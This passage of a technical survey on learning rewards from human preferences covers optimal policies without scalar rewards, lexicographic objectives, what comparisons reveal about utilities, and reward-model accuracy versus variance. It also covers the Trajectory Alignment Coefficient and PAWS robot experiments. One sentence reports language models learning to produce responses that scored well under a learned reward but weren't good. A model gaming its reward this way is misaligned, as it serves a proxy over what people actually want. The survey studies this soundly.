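*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies whether there is still an optimal policy when no reward expresses the judge's preferences. It models the problem as a Direct Preference Process, which consists of observations, actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment whose behaviour may depend on the entire history, and, instead of a reward, a preference relation over lotteries of trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, continuing with it is at least as good as continuing with any other policy.

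Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, a judge considering the task from the start wants the agent to take a certain action as rarely as possible. But after one particular outcome of the first step, she wants the agent to take that action as often as possible from then on, so no policy is best both at the start and after that outcome.

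A weak form of independence, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, rules this out. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same third lottery must leave B at least as good. Mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it. They prove that with completeness, transitivity and consistency, a deterministic optimal policy always exists. One can be found by working backwards from the last step and choosing, after each history, an action whose resulting lottery is at least as good as any other action's. This is the procedure behind the Bellman equation, but it compares lotteries instead of numbers.

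The result covers some preferences that no reward can express, even one that depends on the whole history. One of their examples is unacceptable risk. The judge's score for a policy is its expected utility if it has no chance of an unacceptable result, and βeᵖ if it has a chance p above zero, where β is lower than the utility of any trajectory. (β must also be negative, a condition missing from the paper, or more risk would raise the score.)

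In a delivery example with β = −1, a fast delivery is worth 2, a slow one is worth 1, and hitting a person is unacceptable. A plan with a 1% chance of a collision scores −1.01 and one with a 10% chance scores −1.11, however fast they are. This violates continuity, because no mixture of a fast delivery and a collision is exactly as good as a slow delivery. The mixture scores 2 if the chance of a collision is zero and below −1 otherwise. It also violates independence, because the judge prefers fast to slow, but adding a 1% risk of a collision to both makes her indifferent. Still, the preferences are consistent, so an optimal policy exists. It minimizes the chance of a collision and, if that chance is zero, delivers as fast as it can.

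An ordinary reward can often match this policy in a given environment, even though it can't express the preferences. If fast deliveries have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision and slow ones have none, any collision penalty above 998 makes the slow delivery optimal. If the chance is one in a million, the penalty has to be nearly a million. Some penalty is large enough for any task with finitely many deterministic policies, but no single penalty is large enough for every such task. A designer who settles for matching the policy therefore has to know roughly how small the risks are.

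Colaço Carr and colleagues also show when an agent with limited memory can be optimal. For preferences that meet their three conditions, such an agent has an optimal policy if and only if, for every group of same-length histories it can't tell apart, there is an action that is optimal after all of them. When the staff control the front heater, the two histories that lead to the back office are in the same group but require different actions, so the agent has no optimal policy.

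Their definition is stricter than the survey's standard because it requires good behaviour after every possible history. The policy "front on, back off" isn't optimal by this definition even when the robot controls both heaters, because if the robot leaves the front heater off by mistake, following the policy means leaving the back one off as well.

### Several objectives

Another response to unacceptable risk is to represent preferences with a list of numbers instead of a single number. Hausner proved in the 1950s that this is possible if the preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. To compare two lotteries, we compare the expected values of the first number and move on to the next number only if there is a tie. Such rankings are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order.

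In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) describe a natural case in which two numbers are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom requires that any chance of an unsafe outcome be worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity, the first number represents safety and the second represents everything else. Because independence still holds, a fast plan with a 1% risk of a collision is better than a slow one with the same risk, whereas the judge in the previous example was indifferent.

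Shakerinava and colleagues also extend this to decisions over time. If we add temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ to Hausner's three axioms, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, sums each entry over time with the usual discount, and compares the resulting lists of totals. They report that optimal policies in this setting keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike optimal policies in constrained problems, where the agent maximises one total while keeping the expected value of another within a limit.

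Constrained goals can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a preference reversal similar to this one. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 3 and uses two units of energy, a slow one is worth 1 and uses none, and the robot may use at most one unit on average. Always driving fast breaks the limit, so always driving slowly is better. But if we mix each plan half and half with slow driving, the fast one uses one unit on average and is worth 2, so it is now better. The robot's best policy is to drive fast on exactly half of its trips, chosen at random. No deterministic policy without memory does as well, so a Markov reward can't meet even the weaker standard.

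More expressive goals are usually harder to pursue. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic objectives among those that can express more than a Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both dominant in expressiveness and easy to optimise with current techniques.

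Completeness can also fail, as it did with the cancer treatments that were neither better nor worse than each other. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the judge give four answers: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Their algorithm fits a utility with one component for each objective, such as speed or safety, and the designer has to specify the number of objectives. The result is usually a set of policies that make different trade-offs, not a single best policy.

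Fitting such a utility is harder than fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a loss that is convex in the difference between the two trajectories' utilities. Roughly, "incomparable" should be likely when the first trajectory is much faster but less safe, or much safer but slower. Halfway between these cases, the trajectories are equally fast and equally safe, so "equally good" should be the most likely answer. The loss for "incomparable" is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, which a convex function can't be.

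Another approach is to accept that a Markov reward won't fit exactly and measure how much this matters. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) study how preferences relate to history-dependent utilities and to Markov rewards. Finding a utility with the fewest possible components is NP-hard, but they give an efficient algorithm that approximates a history-dependent utility with Markov rewards. They measure the error by how far the approximation's optimal policy falls short of the best policy, which is what matters under the survey's standard.

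## What comparisons reveal about a utility and whether that settles the policy

Even when some utility would lead to the right policy, a learner has to find it using only the judge's preferences between pairs of trajectories. When outcomes are random, a utility that ranks every trajectory as the judge does may not lead to the policy she would choose.

Suppose a task has only three possible trajectories, worth 0, 4 and 10 to the judge. A safe action always produces the middle one. A risky action produces the best or the worst with equal probability, so its expected utility is 5 and the agent should take it. If the middle trajectory were worth 6 instead, the ranking of the trajectories would stay the same, but the safe action would be better. A judge who never makes mistakes would give the same answer to every comparison in both cases, so we can't tell from her answers which action is best.

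We could settle this by also asking her whether she would rather have the middle trajectory for certain or a coin toss between the other two. Questions of this kind fixed the utilities of the three holidays. But the usual comparisons are between two finished trajectories, not two gambles.

The problem disappears if the task is deterministic and always starts in the same state. Each deterministic policy then produces exactly one trajectory, so the best policy is the one whose trajectory ranks highest, and mixing policies can't improve on it.

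With more than one start state, the ranking may not be enough. Suppose the parcel robot starts half its trips in the corridor and half in the kitchen, never slips, and can't remember in the hall where it came from. The office manager scores crossing the carpet 2 with dry wheels and −2 with wet ones, and crossing the tiles 1. Always taking the carpet averages 0, so the tiles are better. If a wet crossing scored 0.5 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the carpet would average 1.25 and win. (This can't happen if the judge's utility is a Markov reward on the robot's own states, because one policy is then best from every start.)

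### What a judge's mistakes reveal

Real judges make mistakes, and under the Bradley-Terry model this helps the learner. If the three trajectories are worth 0, 4 and 10, the judge picks the worst over the middle one in 1.8% of comparisons, and the middle one over the best in 0.25%. If the middle one is worth 6, these rates swap. With enough data, a learner can therefore tell whether the middle trajectory is closer in value to the worst or the best, and so whether the risk is worth taking. This takes many comparisons, though, because a rate of 0.25% means about one mistake in 400.

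The inference depends on the noise model being right. Suppose the judge makes mistakes because two trajectories look alike, not because they are almost equally good. She ranks the worst and middle trajectories correctly 99% of the time, but the middle and best only 80% of the time. The learner infers utility gaps of log 99 = 4.6 and log 4 = 1.4, so it puts the trajectories at 0, 4.6 and 6. The risky action then seems worth 3 and the safe one 4.6, so the agent chooses the safe action when it should choose the risky one.

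Or suppose she is distracted in 5% of comparisons, whichever pair she sees. If she compares each pair equally often, the best fit puts the middle trajectory exactly halfway between the others. The learner is then indifferent between the two actions, whether the true middle utility is 4 or 6, and more data of this kind won't change that.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what a learner can't determine even from unlimited comparisons, assuming that the true reward is Markov and that the judge bases comparisons on discounted return. The remaining ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data differ in their optimal policies.

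| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all start states; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Error-free choices between gambles on full trajectories | The same, plus multiplication by a positive constant | Yes |
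| Error-free comparisons of segments | Rewards for impossible steps; multiplication by a positive constant; in some tasks, much more | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least as much as for gambles; the exact extent is unknown | Not always |

Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments let the learner recover the actual reward for every possible step. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step 88% of the time, its reward must be about 2. The learner has to know how noisy the judge is to get the scale right. If the judge is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, all the rewards come out twice as large, but the optimal policies don't change.

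In practice, judges compare non-empty clips. Christiano and colleagues used pairs of clips of equal length. Such comparisons can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward, even when that constant changes the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limiting segment length to future work.

Comparisons of full trajectories show how much better or worse each one is than a reference trajectory, but not the reference trajectory's own return. Adding the same constant to every return would therefore leave the comparisons unchanged. Potential shaping does this if all the start states have the same potential. If two start states had different potentials, the returns of trajectories from each would shift by different amounts, which would change the judge's choices.

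If the judge makes no mistakes, what the comparisons reveal depends on the task. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an agent stays in a single state and has two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. With γ = 0.5, one step of the second action returns 1.5, and so do two steps of the first (1 + 0.5 × 1). The judge reports a tie, and only multiplying both rewards by the same constant preserves it. The three-trajectory task is at the other extreme. If each trajectory is a single rewarded step, the learner can replace the 4 with any other number between 0 and 10, such as 6, without changing the order of any two segments.

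Longer trajectories can supply the missing information. Suppose the agent faces the three-trajectory task twice in a row and the judge adds up the results. If the middle result is worth 4, she prefers the best followed by the worst, a total of 10, to the middle one twice, a total of 8. If it is worth 6, she prefers the middle one twice, a total of 12. This ordinary comparison gives the same information as the question about the coin toss, but only because her utility is a sum. If the utility of a trajectory need not be a sum, error-free comparisons determine only the order of the trajectories, while Bradley-Terry comparisons still determine the utility up to a constant. Assuming that utility is a sum over steps therefore gives the learner extra information, if the assumption is true.

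A judge who goes by regret avoids the problem, as Knox and colleagues proved, because her judgements already take the odds into account.

### Moving to a new environment

All of this concerns a single environment. Suppose a learner has found a reward with the right optimal policy for the parcel robot's building, and then someone fills the corridor with boxes, so that only one in ten attempts to get through succeeds. The programmer's reward is −3 for each attempt to cross the kitchen and −1 for any other move, so the corridor route now has an expected return of −12. The kitchen route's expected return is still −5.33, so the robot should switch to the kitchen route.

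The table compares this reward with three others that also make the robot turn left in the old building. The first is a shaped version of this reward, in which each state's potential is the best expected return from that state in the old building. The second rewards imitation of the old policy, giving 0 for each action that policy would take and −1 for any other. The third uses the optimal advantage computed in the old building as the reward.

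| Reward | Left, old building | Right, old building | Left, new building | Right, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer's reward | −3 | −5.33 | −12 | −5.33 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −2.33 | −9 | −2.33 |
| Imitation reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Old advantage | 0 | −2.33 | 0 | −2.33 |

The robot switches to the kitchen with the shaped reward, but keeps turning left and pushing at the boxes with the imitation reward or the old advantage.

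The old advantage fails even though it gives the same expected returns as the shaped reward in the old building, because the two treat the next state differently. Under the shaped reward, a failed attempt to get through the corridor gives −1, because the robot has made a move and its potential hasn't changed. The old advantage of going forward in the corridor is an average over next states, calculated when the attempt never failed, so it stays at 0 however often the robot gets stuck. Potential shaping is safe in every environment because the added term depends on where the agent ends up.

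In the environment where the judge made her comparisons, a reward function and its optimal advantage assign the same regret to every segment. Comparisons based on regret therefore can't distinguish the two, although only the reward function works in the new building. Knox and colleagues showed that using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm, but their result assumes the original dynamics.

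A judge who goes by partial return can distinguish the two reward functions, since moving through the corridor gives −1 under one and 0 under the other. But even this judge has never seen a robot get stuck in the corridor, so her comparisons don't determine the reward for getting stuck. The learner has to assume something about it, for example that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

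Skalse and colleagues prove that the gap can be very wide. Suppose one learned reward gives −3 for every attempt to cross the kitchen, and another gives 0 for a clean crossing and −30 for a slip. If the robot slips in one attempt out of ten, both average −3. Every policy then has the same expected return under both rewards, so a learner given only optimal behaviour or expected returns can't distinguish them. If the floor gets wetter and the robot slips one time in five, the first reward still averages −3 but the second averages −6. Other values for clean crossings and slips that average −3 at the original slip rate could give any average at the new one.

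The theorem applies to every state and action whose transition probabilities change, and to any data that can be computed from the expected returns of actions. It assumes that rewards can vary with the next state. Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories are more informative here than demonstrations, because the judge sees whether the robot slipped, and her choices would show whether the reward for a slip is 30 lower than for a clean crossing.

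### When training stops short of the best policy

Requiring only that the learned utility have the same optimal policy as the judge's can also be too weak a standard in the original environment. Suppose an agent can follow three policies, worth 10, 9 and 0 to the judge, and the learned utility gives them 10, 0 and 9. The learned utility meets the survey's standard because it ranks the best policy first. But if training misses that policy and produces the one with the next highest learned utility, the result is worth 0 to the judge instead of 9. If this happens in one run out of ten, the average is 9 instead of 9.9.

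Some training methods are designed not to maximize utility fully. With a bonus for randomness of weight α, like the one in Contrastive Preference Learning, an agent choosing among these policies would pick each with probability proportional to exp(U/α). With α = 1 and the correct utility, it follows the best policy 73% of the time and the second best 27%, for an average true utility of 9.7. With the swapped utility, it follows the worthless policy 27% of the time and the average falls to 7.3, even though the algorithm has optimized its objective exactly. A penalty for leaving a reference policy, which is used in training language models, has the same effect.

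The standard can also be too strict. A utility that assigns 9, 10 and 0 to the same policies has the wrong optimum, but an agent that maximises it loses only 1. Most people would rather deploy this utility than the one that swaps the last two policies, unless they were very confident in the training algorithm. This is one reason to measure how well a utility agrees with the judge overall, not just on which policy is best.

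### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

One such measure comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return. It uses Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. If P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X₀ the number tied only by the reward and Y₀ the number tied only by the person, the coefficient is

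(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Nobody needs to know the true reward to compute it.

The person can also rank probability distributions over trajectories. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a car can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a sensible person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, the coefficient would have been 1, and the comparisons would not have shown that the penalty for crashing is too small. The return for crashing must be below −90 for the reward to rank staying parked above the gamble.

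The same device shows the error in the three-trajectory task. Suppose the middle trajectory is worth 4 to the judge and the learner gives it 6. The coefficient is 1 if the judge ranks only the trajectories and 0.67 if the judge also ranks the coin toss.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged only if the options in each comparison have the same distribution of start states. Otherwise, shaping can raise the return of one option more than the other and reverse their order.

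The coefficient counts wrong pairs and ignores how large a loss each mistake can cause. In the previous example, one utility swaps the last two policies and another swaps the first two. Both get two of the three pairs right, so both score 0.33. If training reaches one of a utility's top two policies, the first utility can lead to a loss of 10 and the second to a loss of at most 1.

To test whether the coefficient is useful in practice, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water. Everyone saw a ranking of 12 trajectories. Participants chose the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time when they could see it. The ranking came from the score that the researchers later used to judge the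 agents, not from a real expert, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works with human rankings.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human preferences and a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for the task. All of them could check how their weights scored 15 pairs of clips that an expert had judged, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. These estimates are rough because there were so few people, with standard errors of about 20 percentage points.

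The same researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, called Soft-TAC. For each comparison, the loss is 1 − tanh(αd), where d is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's and α sets how sharply the loss changes with d. If the model gives the wrong trajectory a return that is 5 higher, the Bradley-Terry loss is 5.01 and its gradient is still large. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss is almost 2, its maximum, and its gradient is close to zero. Judgements that the model can't fit, such as careless mistakes, therefore have little effect on training.

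Muslimani and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, the best rewards under this loss are exactly those that rank every judged pair correctly, provided the judgements contain no errors and some reward fits them all. They also prove that errors in the judgements don't change the solution as long as each pair's correct answer is more likely than the wrong one.

This robustness prevents the learner from using the rate of mistakes to infer how far apart two trajectories are in utility, since that rate has no effect on the solution. In the three-trajectory task, middle utilities of 4 and 6 are equally good solutions whatever the judge's error rate, and one of them leads to the wrong action. A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry noise can get the spacing right, but it is more likely to go wrong if that assumption is false.

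In experiments with human judgements, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual loss, and did slightly better in two simulated robot tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. All the agents did worse than agents trained on the tasks' standard rewards. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers derived preferences from lap times, the average best lap was 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with the usual loss, a statistically significant difference.

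### Does ranking accuracy predict the policy?

Developers of language models usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better response higher. Several recent studies have checked whether accurate reward models lead to good policies.

Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* predicted results better for best-of-n sampling than for training. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to a prompt, accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. When they used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimization, accuracy helped identify only the poor ones. Reward models that scored between about 50% and 68% gave similar results, as long as they suited the model being trained.

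The three-trajectory task helps explain the difference. Picking from finished responses is like a task without chance, where only the order matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. Training instead shifts probabilities among responses that the model produces at random, and the size of each shift depends on the gaps between their scores.

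Suppose a language model usually gives one of three answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The reward model also gives −1 to a few terrible answers that the language model almost never writes. The ranking may be perfect, but the best answer scores so little above the other two that training barely changes the language model. Multiplying the scores by 50 would help in principle, but developers normally put scores on a standard scale, and the gap between the terrible answers and the rest already takes up most of it.

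Razin and colleagues measure this problem by the reward variance, which is how widely the scores vary across the responses the current policy tends to write. They prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good response much higher than all the others and ranks the rest badly.

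Their main experiment used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They also made a second version of it that ranked every response identically but with smaller gaps between rewards. Training on this version improved the language model more slowly than training on ordinary reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the specially made reward model was included, so it doesn't mean that accuracy usually does harm. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

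For the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With more training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the language model learned to produce responses that scored well but weren't good. So accuracy matters more the longer training continues. Variance also depends on the policy, and Razin and colleagues found that different language models learned best from different reward models.

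Accuracy also depends on the comparisons used to measure it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training data. A standard Bradley-Terry model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours. When the model was given images instead of numerical measurements, the swap reduced its accuracy from 83% to 17%, so it mostly preferred the smaller cube.

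More comparisons of the same kind can't fix this, because a utility for size and a utility for redness fit them equally well. Hwang and colleagues added a short reason to each judgement, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. Training then splits each trajectory's score into a part along this direction and a remainder. The first part has to explain the preference, and in one version the remainder has to be equal for both trajectories.

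When the reward model learned picking and placing together, with opposite colour patterns in the two tasks, adding reasons to the comparisons raised its accuracy for picking with swapped colours from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often with the swapped colours. On the original colours, the reward model's accuracy was nearly the same with and without reasons. A program supplied all the judgements and reasons, and people's reasons may be less reliable.

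## Whether dividing a utility into steps helps learning

Comparisons between segments may not show which step a judge liked, just as they may not show whether she cares about size or colour. A step utility predicts her choice from the difference between the two segments' summed step values, so any step values with the same sums fit equally well. Suppose she prefers a two-step segment to an uneventful one, whose steps both score 0, in 98% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferred segment's step values must sum to about 4, so the learner could assign them as (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4).

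If her utility is a sum over steps, other comparisons can show how to divide it. Suppose she sees the first step followed by an uneventful one. She should prefer this clip to the uneventful segment 98% of the time if the division is (4, 0), 88% if it is (2, 2) and 50% if it is (0, 4). Each new combination of steps gives the learner another linear equation in the unknown step values. With enough different combinations, the learner can determine these values up to the constant that equal-length comparisons cannot reveal.

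When two steps always occur together, like the right turn and the kitchen in the parcel robot's full trajectories, no number of comparisons can show which one deserves the penalty. Putting it on the wrong step doesn't harm an algorithm that plans, because the algorithm adds up the rewards for the whole route before choosing at the dock. But an algorithm that scores each action only by that action's own reward won't count the penalty against turning right if the penalty is on the kitchen.

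Even when the comparisons separate two steps, the learner usually estimates their sum much more precisely than their individual values. Suppose the judge compares the two full routes 400 times, but only 16 of her comparisons show the kitchen without the right turn. If the options are close in value, the standard error is about 0.1 for the gap between the routes and 0.5 for the part of that gap due to the kitchen.

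Neural networks typically have far less data to learn from. Taranovic and colleagues trained on at most 500 comparisons of 64-step segments in their main experiments. These comparisons cover up to 64,000 steps, few of which are likely to repeat exactly, so how the network divides a segment's utility among its steps depends heavily on how it generalises from one step to similar ones.

### Weighting whole segments

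The PAWS algorithm avoids using the division of utility into steps because that division is unreliable. It learns a number A(s, a) for each step, meant as an advantage, and fits the sums of these numbers over segments to the judge's choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. After that, it uses only the sums.

PAWS works from stored data and never runs the policy to collect more. It looks for a distribution over segments that has the highest average A(τ) while staying within a set KL divergence of the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each segment by exp(A(τ)/λ), where λ depends on how far the new distribution may move. PAWS then trains the policy to imitate the reweighted data by maximising

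Σ_τ exp(A(τ)/λ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Every action in a segment gets the same weight. The usual alternative gives each action its own weight, exp(A(s, a)/λ). The table shows the results of both rules for the three divisions of a total of 4, with λ = 2.

| Division of the total | Weights from single steps | Weights from the whole segment |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 7.4 and 1 | 7.4 and 7.4 |
| (2, 2) | 2.7 and 2.7 | 7.4 and 7.4 |
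| (0, 4) | 1 and 7.4 | 7.4 and 7.4 |

With single-step weights, the action the policy copies depends on how the network arbitrarily divides the utility between steps. Segment weights don't depend on that division, but they make the policy copy both actions equally, even if one was a mistake.

A small λ concentrates almost all the weight on a few segments, and a large one makes the policy imitate good and bad segments alike. PAWS chooses λ to reach a target effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a segment's weight. For two segments with advantages of 2 and 0, this size is 1.3 when λ = 1 and almost 2 when λ = 10. PAWS used a target of 10% of the data on robot-arm tasks. In a test on three of these tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a much larger share worked best with 50.

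### The robot experiments

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. For each task they trained an expert policy and saved four versions at different stages, from poor to good. On the door task, for example, the four versions succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time. Each version supplied a quarter of the data. The judge was a program that scored actions by their log-probability under the best version, which for this kind of policy corresponds to the advantage.

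The table gives the average success rate over the ten tasks, with ten runs per task. Behaviour cloning only imitates the data. P-IQL and Preference Transformer pass step scores to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other baselines don't use a separate reward model.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
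| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| The same with a KL term | 42.1% | 67.3% |
| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS with a transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS with a simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

(A further method, DPPO, did far worse than all of these, but it normally relies on a large set of unlabelled trajectories, which it didn't have here.)

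PAWS had a clear lead with 500 comparisons. With 50, it was barely ahead of Preference Transformer on average, and both versions of PAWS did worse than plain behaviour cloning on three of the ten tasks (opening a drawer, pulling a lever and inserting a peg). On four simulated walking and running tasks, one of the two PAWS versions had the highest return at both dataset sizes.

In a test with human judgements, ten people who weren't among the paper's authors each compared 50 pairs of clips for two tasks, and each run used one person's answers. On the door task, PAWS succeeded 86% of the time with the simple network and 82% with the transformer, against 77% for Preference Transformer, the best baseline. On the button task, the two versions reached 56% and 57%, against 55% for Preference Transformer. After correction for the number of comparisons between methods, PAWS with the simple network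 significantly outperformed every baseline on the door task. On the button task, the lead was significant only over behaviour cloning.

These tables compare methods that differ in many ways. A better test of dividing the utility is to keep the learned advantages and change only how the policy uses them. With 500 comparisons, updating on whole segments gave a success rate of 78% for both kinds of network, while updating on single steps gave 67% for the simple network and 63% for the transformer. With 50 comparisons, the rates were 51% and 52% for whole segments and 40% and 44% for single steps. The single-step advantages were therefore much less useful than their sums, even though both came from the same network.

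Longer segments make it harder to divide a utility into steps. The two updates are identical for one-step segments. When Taranovic and colleagues lengthened the segments, using fewer comparisons to keep the total number of steps about the same, the single-step version got sharply worse up to about 16 steps and stayed poor after that. The segment version changed much less. They also trained the transformer on 64-step segments and then cut the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update. Success fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8, almost as low as with single steps.

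Finally, they checked how well each learned policy matched the expert's preferences among actions by comparing the probabilities that the policy and the expert gave to the actions shown in 1,000 segments per task. The average rank correlation was 0.22 after segment updates and 0.05 after single-step updates. Both are low, so even the better policies reproduced little of the expert's ordering. On one task, pulling a lever, segment updates gave the lower correlation, −0.26 against −0.10.

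The data suited PAWS because each segment came from a single version of the policy. The quality of the actions within a segment was therefore fairly steady, and a high total was good evidence that each action was good. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that a segment mixing good and bad actions would need finer weights. Apart from the small human test, all the judgements came from a program with access to the expert.

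### One verdict per episode

Theorists have asked how many trajectories or judgements a learner needs if it never sees a reward for a single step. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that learns only whether each attempt succeeded, as when someone checks a pile of laundry after a robot has folded it. They assume that d known features φ(τ) describe the trajectory and that

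P(success | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · φ(τ))),

where w is an unknown list of weights of length at most B. This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a fixed standard in place of a second trajectory. The features can depend on the whole history, so no Markov reward need exist.

Regret here is the expected number of successes the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. In a task with S states, A actions and H steps, Chatterji and colleagues prove that after N episodes it grows no faster than

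[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^{3/2})] √N,

leaving out logarithms and terms that don't grow with N. The factor κ is large when success is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more verdict then reveals little about the weights. As with Dueling Posterior Sampling, the average loss therefore tends to zero, so an agent can learn without dividing the verdict into steps, provided that d is small.

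The algorithm behind this bound has to find the best policy under an optimistic estimate of the success probability, which may be computationally infeasible. To avoid this problem, Chatterji and colleagues assume that the features are sums over steps and that the agent can reach situations that reveal every weight. An approximate policy can then be computed in polynomial time. But the proved regret grows as N^{2/3} instead of √N, because the algorithm sets aside some episodes for exploration. For a million episodes, N^{2/3} is 10,000 and √N is 1,000. In these two results, dividing the features into steps reduces the computation but not the number of episodes needed for learning.

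Summing features doesn't make the objective Markov either, because the agent maximises the chance of success, not the sum. Suppose that before its last move it can add 1 to its total for certain or toss a coin for +3 or −1. With a total of 0 so far, the certain option gives a 73% chance of success and the coin toss 61%. With a total of −4, the certain option gives 5% and the coin toss 14%, so the agent has to keep track of its total to choose the better option.

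### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from comparisons. They place an interface between the algorithm and the judge, which keeps a set of reward functions that are still plausible and one fixed reference trajectory. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the plausible functions roughly agree on the difference in reward between it and the reference. If they do, the interface returns that difference without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a win rate of 73% corresponds to a difference of 1.

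The true reward has to be in the set at the start, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to tolerate errors of up to some size g in the rewards. The noise in the judge's answers must also follow a known curve whose slope never falls below some α > 0. (The last condition excludes judges who never make mistakes, for the reason that the three-trajectory task showed.) The interface then needs no more episodes than the algorithm would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons is of order

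d² / (α²g²),

leaving out logarithms. Here d measures the complexity of the set of reward functions, roughly how many unknown numbers the learner has to pin down. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn, and not on how many episodes the algorithm runs.

For comparisons of single steps in a small environment, H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons are enough to get within ε of the best policy. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues give a bound that grows with d³. They also give a specialised algorithm whose bound grows linearly with d, though the number of comparisons it needs also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

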